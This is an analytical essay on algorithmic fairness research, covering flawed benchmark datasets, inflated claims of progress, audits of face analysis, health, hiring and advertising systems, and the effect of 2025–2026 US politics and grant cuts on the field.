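The Adult dataset comes from a US government survey of March 1994. It describes 48,842 people, and the task is to predict which of them earned more than $50,000 a year. Researchers used it in a 2009 fairness paper, one of the first to do so, partly because it recorded traits such as race and sex. Popular fairness software later included it as a standard example. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used it, and traced the data back to its source to find out how the $50,000 threshold had affected the results.

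| Group | Share earning less than about $50,000 in 1994 | Accuracy of a standard model on Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% |

The model appears more accurate for Black people and women than for everyone else, which is unusual. This is because few of them had high incomes. A program that predicted a low income for all women, using no other information about them, would be right about 89% of the time.

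Ding and colleagues then varied the income cutoff between $6,000 and $70,000. The gaps between groups changed, and so did the conflicts between fairness criteria and the performance of methods meant to close the gaps. With the cutoff near $25,000, close to the median income, achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more than it did near $50,000. Papers that relied on Adult could therefore understate how much accuracy would be lost to fairness at a more typical cutoff. Results from newer census data also varied greatly between states. A cutoff that somebody picked in the 1990s for reasons unrelated to fairness thus affected findings as well as topics.

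Some papers make a plainer mistake with the German Credit dataset. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 142 papers that report 280 experiments on fair classification. Of the 22 papers that used German Credit, ten took the borrower's sex from a column that does not contain it, so any gap they report between men and women is meaningless. Fabris and colleagues point out that researchers were still making this mistake in 2021, although a correction had been available since 2019.

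### COMPAS as a test set

*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains why COMPAS is a poor benchmark, or standard dataset for comparing methods. Researchers usually treat the recorded outcome as the truth and measure how closely a model matches it, although arrests are only a rough guide to crimes. The dataset also counts arrests up to two years later, often after the case has closed, while a bail decision concerns only the time before trial.

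The other columns have problems too. In one study of criminal justice data, officers recorded race inconsistently, except for people they listed as Black. The same number of past arrests also means different things for different people. Bao and colleagues quote the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. Three arrests there suggested only that a Black man had been living in the city, but that a white man was "really bad news".

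Statisticians can adjust for errors like these only if they know the size of the errors, which nobody knows for Broward County. A method may improve a fairness score on these files without making any court's decisions fairer. Researchers who copy an earlier experiment may also adopt its assumptions, such as that a court's main task is to predict rearrest.

*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) illustrates why the practice persisted. It accepts the criticism by Bao and colleagues but still presents results on COMPAS, because its method improves on an older one that had been tested on it. That decision is reasonable for a single paper, but when hundreds of researchers make it, the field keeps using data that many of its members distrust.

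### Improvements that disappeared

In 2016, Hardt and two colleagues published a simple, fast method that sets a separate cutoff for each group. Researchers widely assumed that a more sophisticated method would do better, and hundreds of papers reported improvements on the 2016 method. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested whether those improvements were real.

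They identified two errors in earlier comparisons. One was to compare methods held to different standards of fairness. Suppose the cutoff method is 78% accurate with exactly equal error rates, while a new method is 80% accurate with error rates four percentage points apart. The cutoff method might be 81% accurate if it were also allowed a four-point gap. The standard software made this error likely because it offered only the strict form of the cutoff method.

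The second error was to compare methods that started from different models. A new method may win because its underlying model predicts better, not because it handles fairness better. Cruz and Hardt therefore took each fair model and reset its cutoffs for accuracy alone, a step they call "unprocessing", to see how good its underlying predictions were. This let them apply the simple method to the best set of predictions and compare everything at the same remaining gap.

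Researchers trained 11,000 models on six datasets, using five popular fairness methods as well as ordinary ones. In every comparison, taking the most accurate model and setting a cutoff for each group matched or beat all the alternatives. Training a model with one of the more sophisticated methods took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model.

Hardt had an interest in the outcome because he helped invent the winning method. The tests also covered only tables of data, not images or text, and only methods with usable software. But Cruz and Hardt released their code, so other researchers can repeat the comparison. The original 2016 paper had also already proved that the cutoff method should be close to the best possible when the predictions are very good. If Cruz and Hardt are right, many published claims of progress were mistaken. Academic careers offer an obvious explanation,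 because papers that report an improvement are easier to publish. However, Cruz and Hardt document only the faulty comparisons, not the motives behind them.

### One dataset, seven versions

Researchers who use the same dataset may prepare it differently. Simson and colleagues found nine papers that tested fairness methods on records of a Portuguese bank's telephone sales. Between them, the papers used seven different combinations of file version, protected attribute (age, job or marital status) and cutoff between young and old.

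Simson and colleagues trained 13 models under each combination and ranked them. Rankings by predictive performance were similar across combinations, with an average correlation of 0.75 (1 would mean identical rankings), but rankings by fairness were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.04. The second-fairest model under one combination was the second least fair under another. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, since a model can treat age groups equally and still disadvantage unmarried people. But it is a serious problem for anyone who reads that a method "is fairer on the Bank data" and assumes the claim has only one meaning.

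Readers often can't tell which choices a researcher made. For half of the 262 prediction experiments, the papers did not state clearly which information the model used, and only 39% of all the experiments came with code.

*One Model Many Scores* (2023) describes how to test for this problem with what psychologists call a multiverse analysis. The analyst lists every reasonable decision about how to build and evaluate a model, runs all the combinations and reports the full range of results. In a trial on public health insurance, different ways of evaluating the same model produced very different fairness scores. Someone who tried several evaluations and published only the most flattering could make an unfair model look fair, a practice known as "fairness hacking".

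Chance can also distort results, because training a model usually involves some randomness and the same program can produce a different model each time. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that among models trained on the COMPAS records, the error rates for each group varied radically from one model to another. Combining the predictions of many models gave a gap in false positive rates of only about two or three percentage points, far smaller than much of the literature reports. These were new models, not Northpointe's own score, so the result does not contradict ProPublica's. But a paper based on one or two models may report a result that is due to chance.

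These studies show that small choices can change the findings, but not that ambitious researchers make such choices on purpose, or even make them more often than others. A better test would follow the same researchers before and after they got permanent jobs, and check whether they then turned to original data, slower projects and less flattering comparisons.

### Politics or easy mathematics?

Much of the evidence is consistent with computer scientists preferring problems they can solve with familiar mathematics. Critics on the right instead expect researchers' politics to determine what they study.

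Cooper and Abrams (2021) argue in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* that computer scientists often assume fairness and accuracy compete because they know how to find the best balance between two competing quantities. Researchers then write about the "cost of fairness" but rarely about the cost of accuracy.

The assumption can fail when the records are wrong. Imagine that a bank's files list 40 of 100 Black applicants as bad risks, but ten of those 40 were reliable people whom prejudiced staff had marked down. A model that judges all 100 applicants correctly will disagree with the files about those ten and appear 90% accurate, while a model that repeats the prejudice will appear 100% accurate. A researcher who trusts the files will report that fairness lowers accuracy by ten points, even though the fairer model is more accurate.

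The treatment of small minorities is even harder to explain by politics. The COMPAS files have six racial categories. Simson and colleagues could reconstruct how 59 papers handled them, and 53 reduced the six to two. In most cases the researchers deleted the records of everyone who was neither Black nor white. Only one paper kept all six groups. A field led mainly by concern for minorities would be unlikely to routinely delete Asian and Native American defendants, even though small groups give unreliable estimates and many fairness methods are easier to write down for two groups than for six.

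Other gaps have mixed causes. None of the 36 datasets that Simson and colleagues examined recorded religion. Three recorded disability or health, but no experiment used that information. Researchers can't study what nobody has recorded. For example, American mortgage law requires lenders to report race but not religion. Politics matters here through governments' decisions about what to collect rather than through researchers' opinions.

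Poverty is a different case, because many datasets contain some information about income or wealth, yet researchers seldom treat the poor as a group to protect. They more often use income as an outcome to predict, or treat it as a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. This somewhat weakens the claim that the field's left-wing members set its agenda, although those members may care more about race and sex. The law, the available data and researchers' politics all give researchers reasons to study race and sex, so counting papers can't separate the effects of these three factors.

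It also cannot separate convenience from corporate influence. Researchers might adjust formulas because they like that kind of work, or because companies that want to avoid regulation would favor it. One reason to think convenience is a sufficient explanation is that research on employment tests drifted from practical problems to competing formulas in the 1970s, long before technology companies funded fairness research.

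Similar patterns occur in other fields. Cruz and Hardt cite studies that found exaggerated progress in search engines, recommendation systems and image generation, where researchers had also compared new methods with weak versions of old ones. Computer vision also relies on a few popular datasets, and Fujimura developed the idea of doable research by watching biologists. Fairness research has the added difficulty of needing records of sensitive traits, which are scarce and often belong to the organizations under study.

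Which problems are doable also depends on a researcher's training. Economists, for example, commonly use a method described in CCC to measure how automated decisions affect people's lives. If a bank approves everyone with a score of 650 or more, people who scored 649 and 651 are nearly alike, but only the second group got loans. Comparing their later lives shows the loan's effect. Researchers have used this approach to study risk scores in courts. It needs no new mathematics, but it needs years of records and somebody who knows how to analyse them.

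The most direct evidence for the influence of convenience is how researchers responded after Ding and colleagues criticized the Adult dataset and released a replacement. The new data came from more recent census surveys, covered up to 3.2 million people, and came with software that made the files easy to download. Simson and colleagues checked a sample of papers from 2023 and found that researchers had quickly adopted the new data, though most of their old habits were unchanged. Critics of the COMPAS dataset offered no equally easy substitute.

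## Did publicity lead to better or worse measurement?

News coverage turned the COMPAS data into a standard test set, although arrest records suited few of the methods that researchers tried on them. Publicity about other systems has led companies, regulators and legislators to adopt particular measures. Publicity improves measurement if later tests measure the harm that people worry about more closely, but worsens it if everyone settles on a number that is easy to calculate and doesn't measure that harm. Well-known disputes over face analysis, health care, hiring and advertising include examples of both.

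### Face analysis

In spring 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman (*Gender Shades*, 2018). Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one widely used set of test photographs and 86% of another, so a program could score well on them while failing badly on dark-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden for their test. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point medical scale.

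| Share given the wrong sex | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

These error rates are the share of women or men whom the program mislabelled, although the paper defines them as one minus the predictive value, which would be the share of "woman" or "man" labels that were wrong. Microsoft's program had an error rate of 10.7% on 566 women and 2.6% on 704 men. Read this way, those rates mean that it mislabelled about 61 women and 18 men, so it labelled about 523 people as women and was right about 96.5% of them. The paper reports that figure as the true positive rate, so it appears to have swapped the names of the two measures. The swap doesn't affect the main finding,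 that IBM's program mislabelled about one in three darker-skinned women.

The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which were of consistently good quality and showed people with a wide range of skin colours. The programs still mislabelled between 24% and 36% of the darker-skinned women, and at most 1.6% of the lighter-skinned men. They concluded that picture quality did not fully explain the gap. They added that skin colour might not be the whole cause, because the training photographs may have included too few people with similar facial features or hairstyles.

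The New York Times reported the study in February 2018 under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". But the study did not test facial recognition, which compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. Police use recognition software to look for suspects.

All three companies released new versions within about seven months. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test with the same portraits, which they had not shared with the companies. The gap between the highest and lowest group error rates had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out. Amazon's program mislabelled 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's mislabelled 23%, rates similar to those of the other companies'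 programs before the publicity.

This comparison suggests that public criticism made the three companies act. It is not a controlled experiment, since nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and both may also have been improving. But the three criticized companies made very large gains in a short time on the exact fault that had been publicized.

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, objected in January 2019. Its *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* correctly points out that guessing a person's sex and recognizing a face are different tasks, which use different software and training data. A police force therefore can't use the error rate for one to work out how often the other will go wrong. AWS's complaint that Raji and Buolamwini had not tested the latest version of Rekognition was weaker, since customers were using the older one at the time.

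AWS reported that a test on 12,000 photographs, covering 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups, but it gave no error rates. It also sorted people by ethnicity, which is a rough guide to skin colour because skin colour can vary widely within an ethnic group. In a separate test of recognition, AWS compared politicians' portraits with a million other faces and found no false matches at a confidence threshold of 99%, the level it recommends to police. That result is reassuring about the recommended setting but doesn't show which setting police use.

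In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs. Many of the algorithms were between 10 and 100 times as likely to mistake one person for another, an error called a false match, in some groups as in others. False match rates were often highest for people from Africa and East Asia, and higher for women than for men. The rates at which the algorithms failed to match two photographs of the same person varied much less. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed hardly any difference between groups.

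The newspaper headline turned out to be roughly right about something the original study had not tested. NIST's figures were also more useful to anyone worried about wrongful arrest, because a false match can lead police to the wrong person. NIST did not test Amazon's program. AWS had explained that its service ran on a large network of computers and that NIST could not download it.

NIST now tests face recognition algorithms continuously and publishes their false match rates by sex, age group and region of birth. Accuracy has improved greatly since 2019, but many algorithms still produce far more false matches for some groups than for others. Buyers can look up these differences before choosing a product, which they could not do in 2017.

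Some companies also stopped offering the technology. In June 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its program, both during nationwide protests about police violence, so the audits were at most part of the reason. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guesses a person's sex, even though it had nearly closed the gap that Buolamwini and Gebru found. A low error rate had not settled whether a company should guess people's sex at all.

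### Health care

Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues raised the health care problem in the journal *Science* in October 2019, and newspapers quickly reported it. A large American hospital had been using a commercial program to choose patients for extra help with complicated illnesses. The program predicted patients' costs instead of their needs, and the hospital automatically put forward the 3% with the highest scores.

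Obermeyer's team compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Illness counts are also imperfect because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. The team therefore also compared test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar, and again found that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

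They then simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until another swap would not have brought in a sicker person. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No working program has produced the 46.5% figure. It came from a simulation that could use illnesses patients were already known to have, whereas a working program has to predict them. When the team trained new programs on the hospital's records, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% if the program predicted total cost, and 26.7% if it predicted the number of chronic illnesses. Choosing a better target therefore nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but left it well below 46.5%.

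The program's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. The maker then worked with Obermeyer's team on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which cut this excess by 84%. The check was not independent, but the maker had little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product.

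New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the maker's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, the same month. Because of the publicity, other researchers learned to ask what a program predicts before they compare its error rates. This was an improvement because the program predicted costs about equally well for both races, so auditors who accepted cost as the target would have found little wrong.

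Awareness of the problem may not have changed routine practice. *From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026) reports a survey of 73 people in the Netherlands who work on machine learning and public health. Most (79%) reported little to moderate familiarity with algorithmic fairness, and about 70% had little or no opportunity for training in it. Few formally tested their models for fairness. Altamirano and colleagues had no complete list of such researchers to sample from, and they treat the figures as exploratory. The survey also can't show what American hospitals did after 2019.

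### Hiring

Concern about biased hiring software led the New York City Council to pass Local Law 144 in 2021, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for race and sex bias. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

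The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio that the federal four-fifths guideline uses, based on the rates at which the tool selects people in each group or gives them high scores. According to AI Audits USA, a website about these audits, auditors flag any ratio below 0.80. Auditors also calculate ratios for combinations such as Black women, the kind of comparison that made the face analysis study famous. But the law doesn't require anyone to show that the tool picks good workers.

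Suppose a hiring program secretly picks 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women at random. The ratio of the two selection rates is a perfect 1.00, so the published audit would look excellent. But if 200 people in each group would do the job well, the program will pick about 60 of those 200 and reject the other 140.

With a perfect ratio, an employer that uses such a program might never even have to show that its selection test relates to the job. The lottery puts no group at a disadvantage, so a discrimination case might not reach that stage.

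*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that when 155 student investigators checked 391 employers in early 2024, only 18 (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3%) a notice to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. SHRM, a human resources association, reports that officials narrowed the law's scope late in the drafting. The city's final rules generally cover a tool only if its output replaces or outweighs human judgement.

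This discretion lets an employer with a poor ratio conclude that its managers make the decisions and publish nothing, while an employer with a good ratio has reason to post it. A researcher who averaged the published ratios could therefore find hardly any bias even if many tools were biased. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the audits.

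In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks among the reasons. According to AI Audits USA, the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group.

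The city has promised to enforce the law more actively, which should produce more audits and make the published ones more representative. But the law doesn't require evidence that the tools work, so more enforcement will not produce any.

Narayanan argues that sellers who advertise bias audits, but avoid outside tests of whether their products predict job performance, have turned public concern about discrimination to their advantage. Narayanan also describes a harm that no ratio for a single program can measure. Employers use these tools mostly for low-paid jobs, in shops and call centres for example, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who design them. Every group of applicants for a call-centre job might get the same ratio, but all of them still have to be assessed by a machine, which better-paid applicants rarely do.

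It is harder to show that bias audits displaced tests of validity. Sellers might have refused those tests anyway, and before the audits employers often chose staff by interviews that were not much better at predicting performance. The New York law created an official list of facts that employers must publish, and legislators could add a measure of job performance to it. But so far the publicity has produced a large effort to collect and enforce a measure that choosing applicants at random can satisfy.

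### Advertising

In 2016 ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race. Three years later, academic researchers showed that Facebook's own software could show an advertisement mostly to people of one race or sex even when the advertiser excluded nobody.

The federal government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in June 2022 over housing advertisements, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, the legal maximum, stopped using one of its audience tools for housing, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

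Whenever a user could see an ad, Meta's software holds an auction. It multiplies each advertiser's bid by the chance that the user will respond, adds a score for the ad's quality, and shows the ad with the highest total. If women are more likely than men to click on an ad, women will see it more often. The new system regularly checks who has been seeing a housing ad, and raises or lowers the bids for particular users to bring the makeup of the audience closer to that of the people eligible to see it.

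The settlement measures the remaining difference as "variance", which here has a different meaning from the usual one in statistics. For each group, it takes the share of views that the group should have received and the share that it did receive. It then adds up the differences, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, and halves the total. If men and women should each get 50% of the views but men get 40% and women 60%, the variance is

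½ × (|0.50 − 0.40| + |0.50 − 0.60|) = 0.10,

or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the views from women to men to remove it. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that Meta had to keep variance at or below 10% by sex for 91.7% of housing advertisements, and by race for 81.0%. These targets apply to advertisements with at least 1,000 views. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates it from surnames and postcodes.

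Under the settlement, an outside reviewer, Guidehouse, recalculated Meta's results, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. But Guidehouse used totals that Meta supplied, so it could confirm the arithmetic but not whether Meta had counted the views correctly. Meta also proposed the reviewer and pays it, although the Justice Department had to agree to the choice.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system without Meta's help. The researchers bought the same advertisement twice, with the same budget of $20 and similar audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records. They labelled one copy as a housing advertisement, which switched the system on, and left the other unlabelled. Real housing advertisements must carry the label, so they used advertisements for other things, such as hair products,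 golf and university courses. They ran 36 of these comparisons, half by race and half by sex.

The system did what the settlement required. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system, but below 10% in all 18 with it, and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex needed less correction, because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 comparisons without the system. Outsiders can't see Meta's target for each group, so Imana and colleagues estimated it from the average results of the advertisements that ran with the system on. They therefore assumed that the system hits its target on average, which may make it look somewhat better than it is.

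The system also had side effects that nobody was required to measure. Advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people with it on, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person they reached. Imana and colleagues looked more closely at the hair product advertisement, which Meta's software tended to show to Black women. In four of six comparisons, the system reduced the advertisement's reach even in the group that had been seeing less of it, and the shares became more equal because the other group lost more.

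This is possible because the settlement counts views, not people. If 100 men each see an advertisement once and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women have an equal share of the views and the variance is zero, but 100 men and one woman have seen it. The targets also count every advertisement equally, whatever its size. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. If housing advertisements follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. Imana and colleagues show that the settlement would allow this, not that Meta does it.

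They also showed that ads can be delivered more fairly without reaching fewer people. They split the $20 into four equal campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For the same money, this usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Advertisers often don't know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to split the campaigns for them.

Meta had voluntarily extended its system to advertisements for jobs and credit, where the settlement sets no targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product advertisement as housing, 43% to 44% of its views went to Black users, close to the estimated target. When they labelled it as jobs or credit, the share was 55% to 60%, closer to the 60% to 65% it got with the system off.

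### When attention helped

The cases differ in who could run a test and in whether a law or a court fixed the measure.

| Case | Could outsiders test without the company's help? | Who repeated the test? | Did a law or court fix the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Yes, by using the service as customers | The original auditor, and NIST for recognition | No |
| Health care | Only with a hospital's records | The program's maker | No |
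| Hiring | Rarely, because employers hold the records | Auditors that employers or sellers choose | Yes |
| Advertising | Yes, by buying advertisements | A reviewer that Meta pays, and Imana and colleagues | Yes |

Measurement improved most in face analysis and health care, where people could replace a measure as soon as they found something wrong with it. After Amazon objected that guessing sex was not the same as recognizing a face, NIST supplied the missing evidence by testing recognition. When cost proved a poor guide to need, Obermeyer's team could try counting illnesses instead. But a New York employer can satisfy the law without finding out whether its program works, and Meta doesn't have to count how many people it reaches to meet its targets.

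A measure that is easy to define in a law may also be easy to satisfy without solving the problem. Lawyers can agree on a ratio of selection rates more easily than on what makes a good employee, so legislators who want to act while the public is paying attention will tend to choose the ratio. Changing the measure later takes another law or settlement, and the publicity that led to the first one may have faded by then.

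Even so, a binding measure with flaws can be better than none. Meta's results for housing were much better than its results for jobs and credit, and the most obvious difference is that a court oversaw only the housing targets. The settlement also stated its measure precisely enough for Imana and colleagues to find its weaknesses. They propose counting people instead of views, setting separate targets for small and large advertisements, and letting the reviewer run test advertisements. These changes are modest, since a regulator could adopt all three and still use the settlement's formula for variance.

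These examples are also famous, so they are a poor guide to the usual effects of publicity. Nobody has a list of the audits that newspapers ignored, or of the faults that companies fixed after a private email. Narayanan, who counts Meta's system among the successes, found it surprisingly hard to identify many adequate fixes to discriminatory algorithms.

Publicity can also make a correction look larger than it was. Journalists prefer audits that report the biggest gaps, and some of those gaps will be unusually big by chance. If someone repeats such an audit on new people, the gap will tend to shrink even if the company has done nothing. Chance can't explain much of the improvement in face analysis, because the second test used the same portraits and Face++'s error rate for darker-skinned women fell by about 30 percentage points. But chance could explain a smaller improvement in an audit of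 a few dozen people.

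## Does the research change when the government's politics change?

President Biden's officials told federal agencies to build diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) into science, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the same agencies to end programmes connected with it. This reversal is a rough test of what drives fairness research. If researchers follow their funders, their topics and vocabulary should have changed when the government did, but if they follow their own convictions, as Domingos believes, they should have kept asking the same questions and looked for money elsewhere.

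The 2025 change of administration is a limited test of whether politics shapes fairness research. Grants often run for three to five years, so many papers from 2025 and 2026 report work that agencies approved under Biden. In addition, many fairness researchers work outside the United States or for companies.

### New federal rules

On 23 April 2025 Trump signed an order against disparate-impact liability, the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule. Under this theory, a practice that disadvantages one group can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) justifies the order by arguing that the theory pushes institutions to rebalance outcomes by race and so violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment.

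An employer can defend a test that selects groups at different rates as necessary for the job, but defending it in court is expensive, so an employer may equalize its selection rates to avoid a lawsuit. The administration is right that disparate-impact liability creates this incentive. The administration's critics can point to *Griggs*, where a diploma rule kept Black employees from promotion. Without disparate-impact liability, those employees would have had to prove that the company intended to discriminate.

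The order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. It also told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides similar state rules, according to the National Association of Realtors. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* explains that Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute. Workers can still sue, and New York City still requires its audits. The order therefore reduced federal demand for one kind of fairness measurement, but the measurement still has uses.

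EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* reports that NIST dropped "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" from the skills it expected of outside scientists working with its AI Safety Institute. Their new agreement asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Then in July 2025, the administration's AI plan directed NIST to remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. A Brookings commentary called this "top-down censorship".

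In May 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium. The National (2026) quotes NIST's explanation that the consortium now has wider goals, including innovation and adoption, and that the change would help carry out Trump's plan. Although NIST removed the word "fairness" from one set of instructions, it still publishes its comparisons of face recognition errors between demographic groups, which are among the most useful fairness measurements that any government produces.

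Britain made a similar change without a change of government. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer focus on bias, according to Fortune (2025). American pressure may have influenced that decision, but governments can lose interest in bias for other reasons, such as greater concern about security.

### Cancelled grants

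The cancelled grants affected researchers more directly. In 2025 the NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, ended or froze more than 3,800 grants with about $3 billion still unspent, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*.

University of California researchers sued over their share of the cuts. In July 2026, the agencies admitted in court papers that they had chosen grants by searching for words connected with subjects such as diversity, gender and COVID-19, and had not assessed each project individually (Zinshteyn, 2026, *White House Used Keyword Screening to Kill Billions in California Research Grants*). They also confirmed cutting projects that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration", according to Higher Ed Dive.

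The NSF used the longest list of words and told the court that it had copied them from Senator Cruz's 2024 report. The list included "injustice" and "prejudice", but also "institutional", "historically" and "discrimination". Statisticians use "discrimination" for a risk score's ability to separate people who will reoffend from people who won't, so a proposal to make bail scores more accurate could match the list without mentioning race.

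Nobody appears to have published a count of cancelled grants for research on fairness in machine learning, and the available records make counting difficult. The NSF gave the court a list of the California grants it had cut but did not link search terms to individual grants, and by May 2026 it had not updated its public list of terminations for almost a year. A few known cases come close to the subject. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that the NSF withdrew two grants from GenderMag, a project that looks for software features that work less well for women.

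Much of the cancelled funding was for work other than fairness research. The NSF cancelled more than 1,100 awards in April 2025, and more than 400 of them came from its education directorate (Education Week, 2025). These included an after-school robotics programme for girls in Chicago. Projects like this try to change who becomes a scientist, whereas fairness researchers examine how software treats people. A total for cancelled "DEI grants" is therefore a poor guide to how many audits or fairness methods lost their funding.

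### The lawsuits in late 2026

The California researchers have won most of their case so far. In June 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered the NSF and two other agencies to restore the grants. On 26 May 2026 a federal appeals court agreed that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by ending grants over the views they thought the research expressed. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, without a written opinion or noted dissent, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026).

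The Supreme Court's refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place but does not endorse its reasoning. Whitehurst (2026) notes in *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts* that the case continues and covers only part of the cuts. The Guardian (2025) reported that a judge in a separate lawsuit allowed the NSF to keep more than $1 billion of cuts in place for now.

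The administration argues that the government does not have to keep paying for research that no longer fits its priorities. According to *Researchers Accuse NIH of Viewpoint Discrimination in New Class Action Lawsuit* (Knott, 2026), seventeen medical researchers who sued the NIH in September 2026 acknowledge that the government may set priorities and choose between proposals. They object to officials using money to silence a point of view. Every government prefers some subjects to others, and an agency that stopped inviting proposals on algorithmic fairness would have a much stronger legal position than one that ended approved projects because their descriptions contained certain words.

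Court orders have not given researchers much security. In April 2026 the NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, alleging that the researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that the grants covered a wide range of subjects and included two that the court had restored. Ross works on Grant Witness, which tracks cancelled grants and supports the researchers who lost them, and sees the suspensions as a new way to pressure a university that had won in court.

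### A new label or a new question?

Suppose a university team has a grant to "audit mortgage models for discrimination against minority borrowers". If it renames the project "testing the reliability of mortgage models across customer segments" but still compares error rates for Black and white applicants, only the label has changed. If it also stops using data on race and compares cities with rural areas instead, the research question has changed too. A keyword search would give the same result in both cases.

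The widely reported fall in DEI research is hard to interpret. In July 2026, the share of NSF awards containing DEI terms was at its lowest since 2001, according to the nonprofit DeepAudit. Stepman (2026), in *Gravy Train Ends*, welcomes these figures as the end of politicized science. They are good evidence that applicants, officials or both now avoid the words, but we can't tell from them how many projects ended and how many only changed their descriptions.

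The best evidence on this difference comes from medicine. In 2025 the NIH told its staff to have "DEI language" removed from grants that did not support DEI activities. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, compared the public summaries of continuing projects before and after the instruction. Of the 5,461 summaries that had at least one suspect term, 39.7% lost every such term within a year, compared with 0.08% the year before.

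The NIH also uses software to read these summaries and count how much it spends on each subject. Among projects in its minority health category that the NIH continued to fund, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with only 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. Anyone who relied on the official count would have concluded that much minority health research had stopped.

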